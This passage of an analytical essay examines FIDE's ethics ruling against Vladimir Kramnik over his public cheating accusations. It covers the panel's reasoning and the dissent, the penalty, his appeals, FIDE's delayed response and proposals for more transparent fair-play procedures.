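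Opinion was more evenly divided on accusations. The majority held that repeatedly linking named players to suspicious results, and inviting readers to draw conclusions, can amount to an accusation even without the words "he cheated". They also held that accusing a particular person requires evidence about that person, not just general worries about online cheating.

Arfa would have acquitted Kramnik of both accusation charges. In his view, publishing statistics is not an accusation, and the rule against unjustified accusations applies only between participants at a tournament. He thought Kramnik had reasonable grounds for suspicion in any case, and cited public remarks by three grandmasters. Fabiano Caruana had written that he no longer respected Titled Tuesday because cheating there went unchecked, Anish Giri had spoken of a "chess mafia", and Alireza Firouzja had said of Naroditsky that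 he "should be banned or something".

The majority had the stronger argument. A list headed "Cheating Tuesdays" implies that the people on it cheated. Caruana's complaint was about the event in general, so it could not identify a cheat. Firouzja's remark was about Naroditsky, but it was another player's opinion and added no evidence. If such remarks were enough to justify suspicion, a few well-known players could create grounds for it just by agreeing with each other in public.

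When the panel dismissed the charge of harm to reputations, it had considered the players' reputations as well as FIDE's, though FIDE's announcement described the charge as harm to its own reputation. The majority held that the players had to bring a claim about their reputations themselves, and none had. Navara was only a witness, so the panel also refused his request for a five-year order keeping Kramnik at least five metres from his board and his teammates' boards. It told him he could file his own complaint.

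### A method nobody could test

The panel declined to decide whether Kramnik's statistical method worked, because he had not disclosed all of it to FIDE's experts. It added that even a reliable method would not have excused his conduct.

Arfa argued that if the experts could not refute Kramnik's method, it was inconsistent for the majority to treat it as an unreliable basis for suspicion. But Kramnik was the one making public claims about other people, and he could have shown his calculations. The majority needed to find only that he had not given enough reason to rely on the method before naming anyone, not that the method was false.

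This is also the right result in practice. If accusers risked punishment only when they disclosed their methods, they would all keep them secret.

The panel also argued, less convincingly, that nobody responsible for other anti-cheating systems uses them to publish data about named individuals. Chess.com had published such data about Niemann in 2022. The cases differ, because Chess.com wrote about one player who had already admitted to cheating, while Kramnik listed many who had not. But FIDE can hardly tell players that naming suspects is always unacceptable while the largest platform does it when a case attracts enough publicity.

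### The penalty and the appeals

The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. The panel banned Kramnik for two years from FIDE competitions and from official roles such as coach or arbiter, but suspended the second year for a three-year probation. It also ordered twelve months of unpaid work for the chess community. It ruled out the fine because it read the code as making bans and fines both principal penalties, which cannot be combined for the same offence. It took into account that Kramnik was a first-time offender, but also that people expect more of a former world champion.

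The year he has to serve affects him less than it would most grandmasters, because he retired from professional chess in 2019, and he can still post online. The probation matters more, because if he commits another breach, he will have to serve the second year too.

Kramnik appealed within a week. Vesti.ru's *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* (2026) reported on 10 July that he wanted a finding of repeated procedural violations. On 16 July he announced that he had also appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, according to Life.ru's *Крамник оспорил в CAS свою годовую дисквалификацию за нарушение этики* (2026). РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026) reported that the court had set a hearing for 4 December.

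Neither appeal had a publicly known result by 5 December. In October the ethics commission's list still gave only the original penalty, but the list is not always updated after appeals. Its entry for Kirill Shevchenko also omits the loss of his grandmaster title, which the appeal chamber had ordered more than a year earlier. The court in Lausanne normally expects athletes to use up a federation's internal appeals before going to it. Kramnik went there less than two weeks after the first ruling, so the arbitrators may first have to decide whether they can hear the case.

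If the arbitrators accepted all of Arfa's dissents from the 2–1 votes, they might shorten Kramnik's ban. To clear him, they would also need to reject the unanimous findings that he was guilty of bullying, failing as a role model and failing to cooperate.

In September Kramnik also said he had sued FIDE for about $675,000 in the district court in Lausanne. ChessBase called it unusual to take a claim against FIDE to a civil court instead of the sports tribunal. A civil judge can award compensation but may be reluctant to reopen a sporting dispute.

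### Did FIDE wait too long?

FIDE's board filed its complaint on 10 November 2025, after the posts had continued for more than two years. The filing came almost eighteen months after the list of twelve players and three weeks after the news of Naroditsky's death. ChessBase's *FIDE opens case against former World Champion Vladimir Kramnik* (2025) carried the announcement three days after the filing.

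FIDE had some reasons to hesitate at first. The games took place on a private platform, and no single post contained a plain accusation. Under FIDE's code, bullying requires a pattern of behaviour, which takes time to emerge. A federation that punishes a critic of its anti-cheating work also looks as if it is protecting itself.

Those reasons had lost most of their force by the summer of 2024, and certainly by June 2025. By then Navara had publicly described what the accusations had done to him. FIDE responded by criticising the way Kramnik presented his claims and inviting him to submit his methods for examination, but it did not open a disciplinary case for another five months.

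The ethics panel noted the delay and found that FIDE had apparently seen no urgency. It also found that the timing strongly suggested grief over Naroditsky's death had prompted the complaint. These findings are damaging because FIDE's rules are supposed to protect players before they come to serious harm. They also help Kramnik argue that FIDE reacted to public anger rather than to his conduct, most of which had long been public.

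The eventual complaint was also poorly prepared. The board relied mainly on web links, although the commission's rules require exhibits as PDF files and FIDE could have saved the posts as they appeared. The panel explained that a linked page can change or disappear before an appeal, and it set aside evidence it could not treat as reliable.

FIDE had options between ignoring Kramnik and banning him. In late 2023 it could have given him a private hearing with Regan and a deadline for disclosing his data. If he refused, it could have warned him to stop naming players while he pursued his complaints through the proper channel. This might still have come too late to spare Navara the worst of his distress, which came within weeks of an analysis Kramnik published in May 2024. But it would have given the players Kramnik named someone to turn to and tested his claim that nobody would listen.

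The case took just under eight months once it began, which is reasonable for eleven charges and dozens of documents, especially since Kramnik asked for more time and parted with his lawyer during it. FIDE could still have asked for a temporary order against naming players during those months. In Shevchenko's case, it obtained a provisional suspension in a day.

### Confidential procedures that players can trust

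FIDE advises anyone in Kramnik's position to use its confidential procedures. Whether players follow this advice will depend on whether they think the procedures work, and outsiders have little evidence about that. According to the list of decisions, the Fair Play Commission has brought or joined 18 cases since 2019, and only one ended with everyone acquitted. This could mean that the commission refers only well-prepared cases, or that the tribunal rarely disagrees with the investigators. Outsiders can't tell which, because the list leaves out the complaints that the commission itself rejected.

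FIDE can keep accused players' names secret and still publish how many complaints it receives, how many it dismisses at each stage and how long it takes to resolve them. It could also publish anonymous summaries of rejected complaints, with the reasons for rejecting them. Players would then learn what counts as evidence, and someone with a weak statistical argument might see the flaw before posting it.

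The complainant also needs an individual answer. Officials could confirm that they have received the complaint, give a date for the next decision and say at the end whether they found enough evidence to proceed. A complainant might leak the answer, but a statement that only says an inquiry has ended does less damage than two years of speculation. Platforms could do the same and exempt good-faith reports to FIDE from any confidentiality clause in players' contracts. That would address much of Kramnik's complaint about silenced players without encouraging anyone to publish names.

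Confidentiality exists largely to protect the accused, so there is little reason to insist on it once an accusation is public. Li and Niemann both needed an early statement of what the investigators were examining, and later a reasoned account of their findings. Associations could let every publicly accused player choose whether to have these published. Some would prefer to avoid further publicity, but a player who wants the full findings published should not have to sue to obtain them.

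Appeals raise the same difficulty. CAS's *List of hearings* names the parties, gives the dates, and states that the public cannot attend unless the parties agree. Kramnik has demanded openness from FIDE and Chess.com for three years, and FIDE says its procedures deserve players' trust. Kramnik or FIDE could have proposed an open hearing, but neither is known to have done so.
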